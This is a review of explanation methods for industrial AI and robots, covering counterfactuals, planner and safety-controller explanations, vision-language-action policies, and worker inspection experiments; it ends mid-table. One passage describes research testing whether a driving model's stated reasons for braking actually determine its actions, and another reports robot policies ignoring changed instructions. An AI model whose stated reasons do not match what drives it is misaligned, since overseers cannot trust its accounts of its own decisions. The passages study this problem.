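To turn a counterfactual into advice, engineers need a causal model, which describes how the state of the machine produces the readings. Suppose they know that a worn-out screwdriver bit adds 0.6 to the torque deviation and 0.5 to vibration, and that the current bit is worn out. They can then work out the effect of a new bit in three steps, following the method of the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

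1. Use the current readings to infer everything that does not come from wear. Without it, the torque deviation would be 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 and the vibration 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
2. Change the cause that the operator can act on, by setting wear to zero.
3. Recalculate the readings and the output. The score is 0.7 + 0.15 + 0.2 + 0.28 = 1.33, so the robot would run.

In this example, neither reading falls as far as the table of single changes requires, so an operator using that table might conclude that a new bit would not be enough.

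Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models. They argue that an accurate one is very hard to build and explain, and that people can use counterfactuals without one to check the data for mistakes. The second argument applies well to sensor faults, because a loose sensor distorts only its own reading, so changing one reading at a time is the right test. The operator learns from the robot's counterfactual that the stop was a false alarm if the vibration sensor reads at least 0.73 too high. The operator could check the sensor's reading with a handheld meter.

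Mothilal and colleagues propose a partial solution, which is to discard counterfactuals that break known causal rules, such as one that gives a person a higher degree and a lower age. A plant could likewise discard any counterfactual with more flow through a closed valve. Such a filter removes impossible suggestions, but it doesn't predict what happens when an operator changes a setting. To predict that, engineers have to estimate a causal model from data or build one with people who know the process.

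Counterfactuals are most like instructions when the features are settings, such as machine speed or embossing pressure on a paper line, because an operator can change a setting directly. Someone still has to know how the change affects the measurements that the model also uses, and whether it takes effect before the predicted fault.

### Sensor histories and forecasts

Many industrial models use the recent history of several sensors, so a counterfactual has to describe a different history. Ates and colleagues introduced a method for this, CoMTE, in 2021. It borrows sensor traces from past cases. For a model that classifies the last hour of a pump's readings as "failure likely", it would work as follows:

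1. Search the training data for hours that the model correctly classified as normal, and pick one that resembles the current hour.
2. Replace the current trace of one sensor with the trace from the normal hour, and run the model. Repeat this for each sensor separately.
3. Keep the replacement that does most to raise the model's probability of "normal".
4. Add further sensors in the same way until the model classifies the altered hour as normal, and report which sensors it took.

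Suppose the model estimates a 90 per cent probability of failure for a given hour. Replacing the bearing temperature readings with those from, say, 3 March lowers it to 60 per cent, and replacing the vibration readings as well lowers it to 20. The operator learns that the model would have classified the hour as normal if these two sensors had behaved as they did on 3 March. They can then compare the two sets of curves and look for the point where they diverge.

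Every borrowed trace comes from real operation, which makes the counterfactual more plausible. The combination of traces may still be impossible, for example if the software replaces the torque trace but leaves the motor current unchanged. CoMTE also needs a suitable normal case, which a newly installed machine may not have.

ForecastCF, which Wang and colleagues presented in 2023, is for models that forecast a number over the coming hours or days. The user sets a target band for the forecast. The software measures how far the forecast is outside the band, calculates how each past reading affects this error (the gradient), and shifts the readings a little in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this until the whole forecast is inside the band or it reaches a maximum number of steps. The method only works with models whose gradients the software can calculate, such as neural networks.

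In an invented example, a model forecasts the next temperature as 0.6 times the latest reading plus 0.4 times the one before. The readings are 90 °C and 80 °C, so the forecast is 86 °C, 6 °C above the target band of 70 to 80 °C. The squared error is 36, and its gradient is 7.2 for the latest reading and 4.8 for the earlier one. Subtracting the gradient from the readings gives 82.8 °C and 75.2 °C, which lowers the forecast to 79.8 °C, inside the band.

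An operator cannot go back and lower either temperature. A counterfactual history can show which part of the past raised the forecast, and it may help the next shift react sooner. To decide what to do now, the operator needs a forecast for each available action. That requires a model that includes those actions and predicts their effects correctly.

### Ranges instead of single values

A point counterfactual such as "vibration 0.27" is more precise than factory operators can achieve or need. An interval counterfactual for the robot would be any vibration from 0 to 0.27. Software can find such a range by starting from a point counterfactual and moving the value until the output changes back, checking the values in between. In a decision tree, the branch thresholds give the limits directly.

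With two features, the ranges depend on each other. If the temperature deviation stays at 1, the robot runs for every combination of torque from 0 to 1.5 and vibration from 0 to 0.6. The highest score in this region is 1.49, at the corner where both readings are at their maximum. If the engineer raises the torque limit to 2, the vibration limit drops to 0.27. Checking the corner is enough for this robot because the score rises with both readings. If a model's score can both rise and fall as a reading increases, the software has to check the whole region.

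Ranges leave room for sensor noise and imprecise adjustment, but an operator could easily mistake them for safe limits. With a torque of 3, for example, the robot would stop even at zero vibration. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish two guarantees. Weak validity means that the output changes if the proposed values replace the current ones and everything else stays the same. Strong validity means that the output differs from the current one in every case that contains the proposed values, whatever the values of the other features.

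Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can at once offer strong validity, propose only new values, and produce an explanation for every case and model. They find that nearly all existing methods offer only the weaker guarantee. A screen that shows a range should therefore also show the conditions under which the range holds, such as "while torque stays at or below 2".

### Importance scores derived from counterfactuals

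Counterfactuals can also produce a feature ranking. If a feature changes in many of the counterfactuals for a case, the model's output evidently depends on it. For the robot, one counterfactual that changes vibration and one that changes torque would tie these two features for first place and give temperature a score of zero. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) computed such scores with DiCE and varied the weight on diversity. Scores from different weights had correlations above 0.96 with each other on all four datasets, so the choice of weight had little effect on them.

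In *Counterfactual-Based Feature Importance for Explainable Regression of Manufacturing Production Quality Measure*, Alfeo and Cimino (2024) tried a related method on more than 440 test measurements from Körber Tissue, which makes machines that press, glue and emboss tissue paper. A decision tree predicted the bulkiness of the finished paper from ten features, including the hardness of the rollers and the thickness of the raw paper.

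The BoCSoRr method looks for pairs of records with similar inputs but very different bulkiness. It copies one feature at a time from one record to the other and checks whether the prediction moves most of the way to the other record's prediction. The more often this happens, the higher the feature places in a global ranking of importance.

Alfeo and Cimino compared BoCSoRr with importance scores from DiCE in ten repeated trials. BoCSoRr's ranking had a correlation of 0.73 with the decision tree's built-in importance measure, compared with 0.23 for DiCE. BoCSoRr took 21 seconds and DiCE took 39. The two methods disagreed most about features that were strongly correlated with other features.

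Experts from the company had also chosen thickness, weight and the number of layers as the features that should matter. Alfeo and Cimino counted how many of the ten features each method placed in the same group as the experts, "important" or "unimportant". The average was 66 per cent for BoCSoRr and 58 per cent for DiCE. A method that picked three of the ten features at random would also agree with the experts on 58 per cent of them on average. BoCSoRr's result means that about 1.3 of its top three features were among the experts' three. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the decision tree learned to use features that the experts considered unimportant.

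### Why software rarely finds the best counterfactual

A search can produce a valid counterfactual without showing that it is the nearest one. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews what has been proved about how hard it is to find the nearest one. Software can find it efficiently for a single decision tree or a simple linear classifier, but the problem is NP-hard for common neural networks and for models that combine many trees. No known algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only moderately with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

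Artelt and colleagues prove that approximation is hard too. They consider Wachter and colleagues' objective, which combines the distance with the error in the output. For neural networks with one hidden layer, models that average many trees, and nearest-neighbour models, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within any fixed multiple of the best one, or even within a multiple that grows exponentially with the size of the model. The proofs assume, as is standard, that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution.

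These results concern the worst case and models with yes-or-no inputs. Artelt and colleagues describe continuous features, which include most sensor readings, as largely unexplored, and they found no results for counterfactuals that take causes into account. They suggest that developers settle for a counterfactual with reasonable properties instead of aiming for the best one.

Finding the smallest change that would have altered a model's output is often easier for an operator's screen than the theory suggests. If the operator can adjust only five settings and each has ten sensible positions, there are 100,000 combinations, and many models can evaluate all of them quickly. With hundreds of features, the software should describe its result as a small change that would have altered the output, not the smallest.

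### Choosing one counterfactual among many

Many counterfactuals are valid for the same case, so whoever provides the explanation can choose the one that suits them. For the stopped robot, the counterfactuals for torque and vibration are both true of the model, but the first suggests a problem with the housings and the second a problem with the tool. The supplier of the screwdriver might therefore prefer to display the one for torque.

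Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, call a counterfactual cherry-picked if it is not the top-ranked candidate under the rule the provider actually uses. They also examined whether an auditor could detect this. In their experiments, a provider used DiCE to explain a model that predicts income, and avoided every counterfactual that would change a person's sex, relationship or marital status.

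When the provider claimed to choose the nearest counterfactual, an auditor with the full code could find better ones that the provider had withheld. The auditor found nothing wrong in the first ten cases when the provider claimed to choose the counterfactual with the fewest changes, but after extending the check to 100 cases, the auditor found eight in which a better one existed.

Detection is even harder when the auditor doesn't know the random seeds. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs with different seeds, each averaged over 500 cases. In 25 pairs, the run that avoided the sensitive features changed fewer features than the unrestricted run. The version of DiCE in these tests tries random changes and stops at the first one that works, so chance affected the result as much as the deliberate selection did.

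The same randomness can affect an operator even when the supplier doesn't intend to mislead. Two requests to explain the same stop could produce different counterfactuals, and the operator could waste time looking for a change in the machine. Hinns and colleagues recommend that providers fix and disclose the seeds, the settings and the amount of computation. An auditor can then reproduce the explanation, but this doesn't show which alternatives the provider tried and left out.

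### Standard metrics and human ratings

Developers usually compare counterfactual methods using metrics such as sparsity (how few features change) and closeness to the original input. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026), for example, states that changing fewer features makes a counterfactual easier to interpret. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, tested whether such metrics match people's judgements.

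They trained models on three public datasets about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They generated counterfactuals with a method that searches near typical examples of the desired class. The method found a valid counterfactual for only 42 to 50 per cent of the test cases, depending on the dataset. From these they selected 85 that differed widely on seven metrics: number of changed features, distance from the original, distance from the training data, variety of the changed features, agreement of a second model, a "trust score", and the share of the most important features that the counterfactual changed. The trust score measures how much closer the altered case is to training examples of its new class than to those of any other class.

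In the final sample, 167 people from an online platform each rated 12 counterfactuals. For each one, they judged whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. This produced 2,004 sets of ratings, or about 24 per counterfactual. Because the answers to the five questions were closely related, Liedeker and colleagues averaged them into one quality score.

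Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score had a statistically significant correlation with the quality score, at 0.31. The correlations for the other six metrics were all below 0.1 in absolute value. The results also differed between datasets. For mushrooms, Liedeker and colleagues report a preference for fewer and smaller changes, and for obesity, a preference for more comprehensive explanations. They found no clear relationship for heart disease.

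The direction of these preferences is less certain than their inconsistency. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), and the paper doesn't mention reversing it before calculating the correlations. If it wasn't reversed, people preferred more changes for mushrooms and fewer for obesity.

Combining metrics did little to help predict the ratings. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics with five types of prediction model. On average, every type predicted the ratings worse than guessing the mean rating. In the example they present in detail, satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best combination used three metrics and accounted for about a third of the variation.

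The study had only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, so it could reliably detect only strong relationships within each dataset and may have missed weaker ones. The participants were members of the public who judged the explanations but did not have to act on them. An operator who has to restart a robot may care most about whether the proposed change is possible on the machine, which neither the seven metrics nor the five questions covered.

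## How explanations are drawn from a robot's planner, program or safety controller

The counterfactuals described so far explain one output of one model, but a robot's behaviour usually comes from several pieces of software. A planner assigns the tasks, a program sets the movements, a vision system locates parts and people, and a safety controller can override the rest. An operator who asks why the robot stopped may need an explanation drawn from the safety controller, while one who asks why it fetched housing B before housing A needs one drawn from the plan. A ranking of the vision system's inputs would answer neither question.

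Timing also makes a robot's actions harder to explain. A forecast about a pump doesn't change the pump until someone acts on it, but a robot's movements change what its own sensors record next, as Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) point out in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*. If the arm nudges a part at 10:02 and drops it at 10:03, the readings from 10:03 may not contain the cause of the drop.

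Explaining every step would overwhelm the operator, so explanations have to be selective. In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) explained only the steps where the choice of action affected the rest of the route. At one point on their grid map, the robot's expected route was about 5.7 squares if it went east and 9.7 if it went south, so they included that step. The researchers asked 100 people online to rate different explanations of such routes. Leaving out the unimportant steps saved reading time, but people felt they understood the route less well.

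### Questions put to a safety controller

Safety stops are easier to explain than most robot behaviour because explicit rules usually trigger them. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration*, take their explanations directly from those rules. At each time step t, the controller describes the situation as:

Sₜ = ⟨Hₜ, Rₜ, Eₜ, P⟩

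Hₜ covers the worker, including position and direction of movement. Rₜ covers the robot's pose, speed and load, and Eₜ covers the surroundings, such as an obstructed view. P contains the safety limits, such as the minimum distance between worker and robot. The task plan proposes an action, and the controller replaces it with a safer one if the situation breaks a limit. It then stores a record:

Dₜ = {Sₜ, uₜ, Cₜ}

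Here uₜ is the action that the robot took and Cₜ is the set of active constraints, meaning the safety rules that applied at that moment. The software uses this record to answer three types of question:

- **"Why did you stop?"** It looks up the constraint in Cₜ that triggered the stop.
- **"Why didn't you continue lifting?"** It considers the alternative action and finds the limit in P that this action would break.
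- **"What if I step back?"** It copies the recorded state, changes the worker's position, and checks all the constraints again. It uses the same limits P, so no question can persuade the robot to accept a smaller safety distance.

In Xu and colleagues' example, a robot carries steel beams across a construction site. A forklift blocks its view while a worker walks behind stacked materials. The vision system's visibility confidence, an estimate of how reliably it can see the area, falls to 0.52, below the minimum of 0.60, so the robot slows down. When the worker asks why, it answers that its sensing confidence is too low. However, the paper's list of rules prescribes a pause for this constraint, not a slowdown, so the correct behaviour is unclear.

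Several constraints can be active at once. To extend the example with invented details, suppose the worker is also 1.2 m from the robot and the minimum distance is 1.5 m. The robot stops if the distance limit is broken and pauses if the visibility limit is broken, and stopping takes priority.

| Situation checked | Distance (minimum 1.5 m) | Visibility (minimum 0.60) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 1.2 m | 0.52 | Stop |
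| Worker steps back | 2.0 m | 0.52 | Pause |
| Forklift leaves | 1.2 m | 0.80 | Stop |
| Both | 2.0 m | 0.80 | Continue |

If the answer to "why" mentioned only the distance, the worker would step back and find the robot still didn't move. Asking "what if" would have revealed the second constraint. But the check covers a single moment, so it doesn't predict whether the forklift will be back ten seconds later.

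Xu and colleagues also describe a worker who offers to guide the robot past the forklift. The software checks the offer and allows a manual mode if the worker stays within 1 m of the robot's right side. Elsewhere they give 1.5 m as an example of the minimum distance, and if that limit applied here, the guide would trigger a stop. They mention an order of priority among the rules but do not state it, so a reader cannot tell how the controller would resolve the conflict.

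The system is a small rule-based prototype, which Xu and colleagues demonstrated on a simulated trace but did not test with users. Their argument that such a dialogue helps workers resume a task safely is plausible, but so far it is based only on the system's design.

### Comparing a plan with the operator's alternative

A plan for several robots rarely has a single rule behind it. Whether a robot should take a task depends on its abilities, its route and everything else it has to do. Schneider, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CE-MRS*, explain such a plan by working out the alternative that the operator has in mind:

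1. The operator asks why a particular robot does not do a particular task.
2. The software assigns the task to that robot and runs the scheduler and motion planner again, which produces a complete alternative plan.
3. If the alternative is impossible, the explanation gives information about the cause, such as an ability that the robot lacks.
4. If it is possible, the software compares the two plans and lists the changes in task assignments and the differences in time that exceed a threshold of 10 per cent.

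In one of their emergency-response examples, the plan sends an ambulance to clear debris, and the operator asks about using the dump truck instead. The explanation shows that the total time would rise from 45.55 to 63.4 minutes. It also lists the speeds the planner used, 4 metres per second for the dump truck and 40 for the ambulance. The researchers had planted an error in the ambulance's speed, which is really 8, and an operator who knows the vehicles could spot it. The explanation gives the increase in time as 32 per cent, apparently because it divides by the average of the two times. Compared with the original plan, the increase is 39 per cent.

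Schneider and colleagues tested CE-MRS with 22 people from a US university. Each worked through six scenarios with four robots and seven tasks, and four of the scenarios contained five planted errors each. Half used CE-MRS. The other half used an earlier method that also compares the plan with the user's alternative, but presents the differences in a table and, if the alternative is impossible, reports only that it cannot run.

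Participants with CE-MRS corrected 62.7 per cent of the errors, compared with 29.5 per cent for the other group. They also made fewer unnecessary changes, averaging 1.3 compared with 5.2. Their advantage came from correcting errors in the robots' abilities and the tasks' requirements, which CE-MRS displays. The groups did not differ significantly in correcting errors in speeds. Because both methods answer contrastive questions, the result supports showing the planner's inputs but does not establish that contrastive explanations are better than other kinds. The study also had no group without explanations.

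The participants were much worse at recognising whether they had fixed every error. After making their corrections, they judged whether the plan was correct, and only 18.2 per cent of these judgements were right with CE-MRS and 22.7 per cent with the tables. Three quarters of the CE-MRS scenarios still contained at least one error after correction, so an operator could fix some of the errors and still approve a faulty plan.

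### Answers from an agent's goals and rules

Some robots choose their actions from a tree of goals, in which each goal branches into steps or alternative ways to achieve it. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) covers belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which are software of this type. Their explanations refer to their goals, the conditions that held, and their preferences among the available options.

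Winikoff's example is an agent that fetches coffee from a kitchen and needs a staff card to get in. A full explanation of why it took its own card has six parts, including the goal of getting kitchen coffee and the fact that a colleague with a coffee machine was out. If someone asks why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, the software drops whatever applies equally to both options. This leaves two parts, that its own card was available and that it prefers to use that one. In 1,000 randomly generated trees, the length of the typical contrastive answer stayed about the same while the full explanations grew beyond ten parts.

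Winikoff tested whether explanations benefit people by analysing the answers of 104 participants who read online about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. They received contrastive explanations, full explanations or none. Median trust was about half a point higher on a five-point scale with contrastive explanations than with full ones. Neither kind produced significantly different trust from no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people given the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none.

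Participants preferred the shorter, contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the rest. One of the less popular contrastive explanations said why the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that participants had not been thinking of tossing, and recommends letting the user name the alternative. Participants rated their trust in systems that behaved properly, so the study cannot show whether contrastive explanations would help anyone notice a mistake.

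A contrastive question concerns something the robot did. In *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà tested the effect of adding a counterfactual statement to the explanation, saying what the robot would otherwise have done. They placed a social robot in the entrance hall of a university building for four days. The robot scored each person in view on how reliably it had detected them and how engaged they seemed from their distance and gaze. It greeted the highest-scoring person, or nobody in particular if all scores were low.

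The software searched for explanations by changing one variable at a time, recalculating everything that depended on it, and looking for the value at which the decision changed. For example, moving person A further away also lowered A's engagement score. The search might find that the robot greeted A because A was less than 3 m away.

The 92 participants saw a picture of the robot's last decision before they approached. One group read only what the robot had done. A second group also read a reason, for example that person A was looking at the robot. The third group read the reason and a counterfactual statement, for example that the robot would have addressed person B if A had been looking away. Everyone then predicted what the robot would do in a similar situation. A correct prediction scored 1, a wrong one scored −1, and "I don't know" scored 0.

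The average score was 0.06 without a reason, 0.23 with a reason, and 0.03 with a reason and a counterfactual. Love and colleagues report that giving a reason significantly improved predictions, but adding the counterfactual cancelled the improvement. They suggest that the extra sentence may have been too much to take in, or may have encouraged the false idea that the robot would have preferred to greet someone else. They did not measure mental effort or confusion.

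These findings are less certain than the significance tests suggest. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9, and with around 30 people per group, an ordinary comparison of the averages would find no significant difference. The paper does not explain why its regressions found one. Still, the study gives no sign that the extra sentence helped, which is a reason to test a counterfactual before adding it to an operator's screen.

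### Explaining an optimised robot program

Technicians who set up a robot may have to decide whether to accept a program that AI has adjusted. *Human-AI Interaction in Industrial Robotics* (Alt, Zahn and colleagues, 2024) describes an interface built for this decision. The software trains a neural network to predict the robot's movements and contact forces from the program's settings. It then searches for settings that meet goals such as a shorter cycle or a higher chance of success, and it can also limit the forces.

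The interface uses bars to rank the settings by their relevance to the network's prediction. Unlike sensor readings, these settings can be changed directly by a technician. After the optimisation, the user can change a setting and see how the predicted movement and forces change. Alt and colleagues intend this as a plausibility check. If a user raises the speed and the predicted contact force falls, something is probably wrong with the network.

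In a preliminary study, 12 people used the interface to optimise a program in which a robot fits a gear onto the axle of a small electric motor. All were men with university degrees who were familiar with robotics, and eight had little experience with AI. They generally found the interface useful but did not fully understand the relevance bars. The AI novices had more trouble understanding what the system would predict.

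The survey had no comparison without explanations, so it cannot show whether the explanations improved anyone's decisions. Alt and colleagues planned a study with 120 participants that would vary the amount of explanation and the amount of control separately. This could show whether people benefit from understanding the optimiser or only from being able to adjust it.

### Reading the record and approximating the model

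These systems differ in faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the software computed. Xu and colleagues' software answers "why" by retrieving the constraint that the controller used to choose the action, so the answer is faithful if the record is complete. Winikoff's answers come from the goal tree that determines the agent's actions, and CE-MRS runs the real planner on the alternative.

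Alt and colleagues' interface is less direct, because its relevance bars describe a network that imitates the robot program. The bars could be accurate for the network while the robot behaves differently, especially with settings unlike those in the training data. The technician can check by running the program, preferably at low speed and with nobody nearby. Love and colleagues' method falls in between, because it uses a causal model they wrote to match the robot's rules. If someone changed the rules without updating the model, the explanations would become wrong with no visible sign.

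A faithful explanation can still mislead an operator about the world. The planner did use a speed of 40 metres per second for the ambulance, as the explanation reported. In the construction example, a dirty lens could lower the visibility confidence to 0.52 just as the forklift did, and the controller would record the same broken limit. An engineer might need a heatmap or another post-hoc explanation to find out why the vision system produced 0.52, because many vision systems are neural networks.

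A faithful answer can also contain very little information. The screwdriving robot's safety record would show only the score and the limit, which the operator already sees on the panel. The record identifies the rule that stopped the robot, but the operator still needs the ranking or counterfactual to understand the score.

### Policies that turn images and instructions into motion

A learned policy is a model trained on data to choose a robot's actions. Vision-language-action models are learned policies that take camera images and a written instruction, often with the robot's joint positions, and directly output movements. They provide no list of broken constraints to look up and no separate plan to compare.

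Few operators work with such policies yet. Kube and colleagues assessed 324 general-purpose models for robot manipulation, including vision-language-action models, against 149 criteria for industrial use, and even the best model met only a fraction of them. A plant that adopted such a model could put a rule-based safety controller around it. The operator would then get a faithful explanation of a safety stop, but not of why the arm had reached for the wrong part.

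An explanation can rank the policy's sources of information. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) calculated Shapley values for four inputs: an external camera, a wrist camera, the robot's body position and the instruction. They divided each task into phases and treated each input in each phase as a separate feature. To remove a feature, they replaced it with an average image, an average body position or an empty instruction. Because an early mistake changes everything the robot sees later, they then reran the whole task in simulation and recorded whether it succeeded.

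The most important input changed between phases in 25 of the 30 tasks, which a single ranking for the whole task would hide. In one group of tasks, the instruction mattered most at the start, and the wrist camera and body position became more important later. When Kim and Park removed the top-ranked inputs, success fell further than when they used a ranking based on the immediate change in movement. Their ranking scored 0.81, the movement-based ranking 0.67 and a random ranking 0.28. A simpler version that ranked the inputs within each phase separately scored 0.80, which was not clearly worse.

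The calculation is too slow for an operator beside a stopped robot. Tasks most often had five phases, which gives 20 features. Kim and Park used 128 random orders, so ranking 20 features requires 2,688 simulated runs. They studied one policy, only in simulation, and defined each task's phases from one successful attempt. An engineer could use such rankings to decide which camera needs a backup, but the plant would first need an accurate simulation of its own workstation.

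Heatmaps also have to account for time. A robot following the instruction "go past the shelf, then turn left at the door" may turn because of something it saw several images earlier. In *Explaining Navigation Decisions*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2026) report that existing methods give similar explanations even when the robot has moved on to a different part of the instruction. Their method estimates which part the current action belongs to and adds the relevant earlier images to the explanation. They also applied it to a real humanoid robot.

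*STACHE* (2025) looks for the smallest change in the robot's situation that would make the robot's policy choose another action, and also describes the surrounding situations in which the action would stay the same. This works well when the actions are distinct, such as "lift" and "wait". Steering angles and speeds are continuous, so almost any change in the input alters them slightly. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR* (2025) therefore looks for laser-scanner readings that would have brought the action into a chosen range. For example, an operator could ask what would have made a vehicle turn left by at least 20 degrees.

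A counterfactual explanation can also leave the situation unchanged and vary the robot's actions. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for alternative actions that would have led to a better outcome. This could help an engineer improve a policy, but it does not explain why the policy chose the original actions.

Engineers can change the scene in a camera image and observe how the robot's response changes. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) creates pairs of scenes that differ in appearance but require the same action, and checks which differences change the policy's movements. The results help engineers choose further training examples. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) tests whether a driving model's stated reasons determine its actions. If the model cites a pedestrian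 as its reason for braking, the researchers remove the pedestrian from the image and run the model again. If the stated reason changes but the car brakes as before, the original reason probably did not determine the braking.

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene the same but asked the robot for a different object that was visible and within reach. In simulation, four policies still went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials. On real robots, the policy π0.5 went for the original object in 80.8 per cent of trials and the requested one in 10.8 per cent. For another policy, GR00T N1.7, the figures were 94.2 and 4.2 per cent. The policies had apparently learned to associate each scene with one object.

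Language did affect the policies. In one group of simulated tasks, replacing the instruction with an unrelated sentence cut π0.5's success rate from 98.0 to 11.7 per cent. Simple classifiers that Jiang and colleagues trained on the internal values of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 also identified the newly requested object almost perfectly. The policies therefore contained this information, but it rarely determined which object the robot picked up.

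Any explanation that reports what a policy has represented internally may fail to match what the robot does. An operator might ask for the short screw, see "target: short screw" on the screen, and watch the arm pick up the long one. Before relying on such a display, an engineer can put both screws in front of the robot, change only the instruction, and see whether the arm changes direction.

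## Inspection experiments: when explanations help workers catch AI errors

Testing whether an explanation helps workers catch an AI model's errors requires an experiment in which they make decisions with and without it, whereas an engineer can test alone whether the explanation matches the model. The strongest evidence that explanations help comes from a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked workers there to look for defects in images of circuit boards with the help of an AI system that was occasionally wrong.

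### Circuit boards at Siemens

Each worker judged the same 200 images in random order. Of these, 172 showed faultless boards and 28 showed boards with a missing, wrong or faulty component. Each image appeared next to a reference picture of a faultless board and a quality score from 0 to 100. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often it did.

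Senoner and colleagues randomly assigned the workers to two groups. One group saw only the AI's scores, while the other also saw a heatmap that coloured the places where the board seemed to deviate from a faultless one. Everyone had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per image. Of the 56 workers, six ran out of time and two approved every board. The remaining 48 averaged almost 14 years' work experience and made 9,600 assessments.

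The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faultless boards a worker approved and the share of defective boards they rejected. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because a worker who approved every board would score 86 per cent on it, but only 50 per cent on balanced accuracy.

Balanced accuracy averaged 88.6 per cent with the score alone and 96.3 per cent with the heatmap, a difference of 7.7 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). Workers with heatmaps found 93 per cent of the defects, while those with only the score found 82 per cent. Both groups took about five seconds per image, with no significant difference. The figures are the same in Senoner and colleagues' preprint and in the December 2024 published version, which adds the confidence intervals.

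Workers with heatmaps also overruled 96.9 per cent of the AI's wrong predictions, while those with only the score overruled 86.4 per cent. This is direct evidence that an explanation can help people catch AI errors, and it comes from experienced workers doing a copy of a real inspection job. Nearly three quarters of those with heatmaps did better than the AI would have done alone.

However, the AI's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong about only five of the 200 boards, missing two defects and giving low scores to three faultless boards. On average, workers caught 4.8 of the five errors with a heatmap and 4.3 without. Since everyone saw the same five boards, one unusual board could have noticeably affected the result.

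### Chest X-rays

Senoner and colleagues ran a companion experiment online with 113 radiologists in the United States. Each looked at 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lung lesion, and again saw either a score alone or a score with a heatmap. Balanced accuracy was 83.8 per cent with the heatmap and 79.1 per cent without it. But radiologists with heatmaps overruled 50.8 per cent of the wrong predictions, compared with 57.7 per cent for those without.

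The AI was again wrong about five images. The table converts the percentages from both experiments into average counts per participant.

| | Boards, score only | Boards, with heatmap | X-rays, score only | X-rays, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions followed | 182.3 of 195 | 192.3 of 195 | 32.6 of 45 | 36.9 of 45 |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 4.3 of 5 | 4.8 of 5 | 2.9 of 5 | 2.5 of 5 |
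| Mistakes in all | 13.4 | 2.9 | 14.5 | 10.5 |

In both experiments, the heatmap helped mainly because people followed more of the AI's correct predictions. The factory workers made about ten fewer mistakes with it, but only half a mistake of that reduction came from catching more AI errors. With the score alone, they missed five of the 28 defects on average, although the AI had flagged all but two. A worker who saw only a low score could look over the board, find nothing and approve it, whereas the heatmap showed workers where to look again.

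The radiologists improved only on healthy X-rays. Those without heatmaps reported a lesion in about 14 of the 43 healthy images, compared with about 10 for those with heatmaps. Both groups found 90.4 per cent of the lesions, more than the AI's 71.4 per cent. Senoner and colleagues attribute the equal detection rates to caution, because missing a lesion is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

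It is less clear why heatmaps seemed to help factory workers but not radiologists to overrule wrong predictions. Chance may be the whole explanation. The difference among radiologists amounts to about a third of an X-ray per person, and Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for it. If the difference is real, there are several plausible reasons:

- **Ease of checking.** A worker can compare a coloured spot with the same spot on a faultless board and see that a component is missing. A radiologist who looks at a coloured area of lung may still be unsure whether a faint shadow is a lesion.
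- **Type of heatmap.** The heatmap for the boards marked deviations from a faultless product. The one for the X-rays marked the regions most relevant to the model's prediction, which may look plausible even when the prediction is wrong.
- **Quality of the AI.** Its balanced accuracy was 95.6 per cent for the boards and 82.2 per cent for the X-rays.

The two experiments differed in all these respects at once, so they cannot show which difference matters. Mixed results are common in medicine. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes both positive and negative effects of explanations and of telling clinicians how uncertain the AI is.

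### Chocolate moulds and misplaced highlights

In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) varied how well the heatmaps located the defects, which Senoner and colleagues did not do. They ran two laboratory experiments about a chocolate factory. Participants had five seconds to look at an image of a mould with 81 chocolate bars and decide whether one of them was faulty. Before seeing each image, they read whether the AI had classified the mould as faulty.

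In one half of the experiment, participants saw only this verdict. In the other half, whenever the AI reported a fault, a red box also marked the fault's supposed location. Müller and colleagues used no real AI, but chose the verdicts and placed the boxes by hand to control exactly what was wrong in each case.

Each experiment had 30 participants from a university's volunteer pool. The first used six kinds of fault, including obvious ones such as air bubbles. The second used only fractures, which were the hardest to see, and had more even lighting. The table shows the percentage of wrong decisions.

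| AI verdict and position of the box | Share of images | First experiment, verdict only | First experiment, with box | Second experiment, verdict only | Second experiment, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
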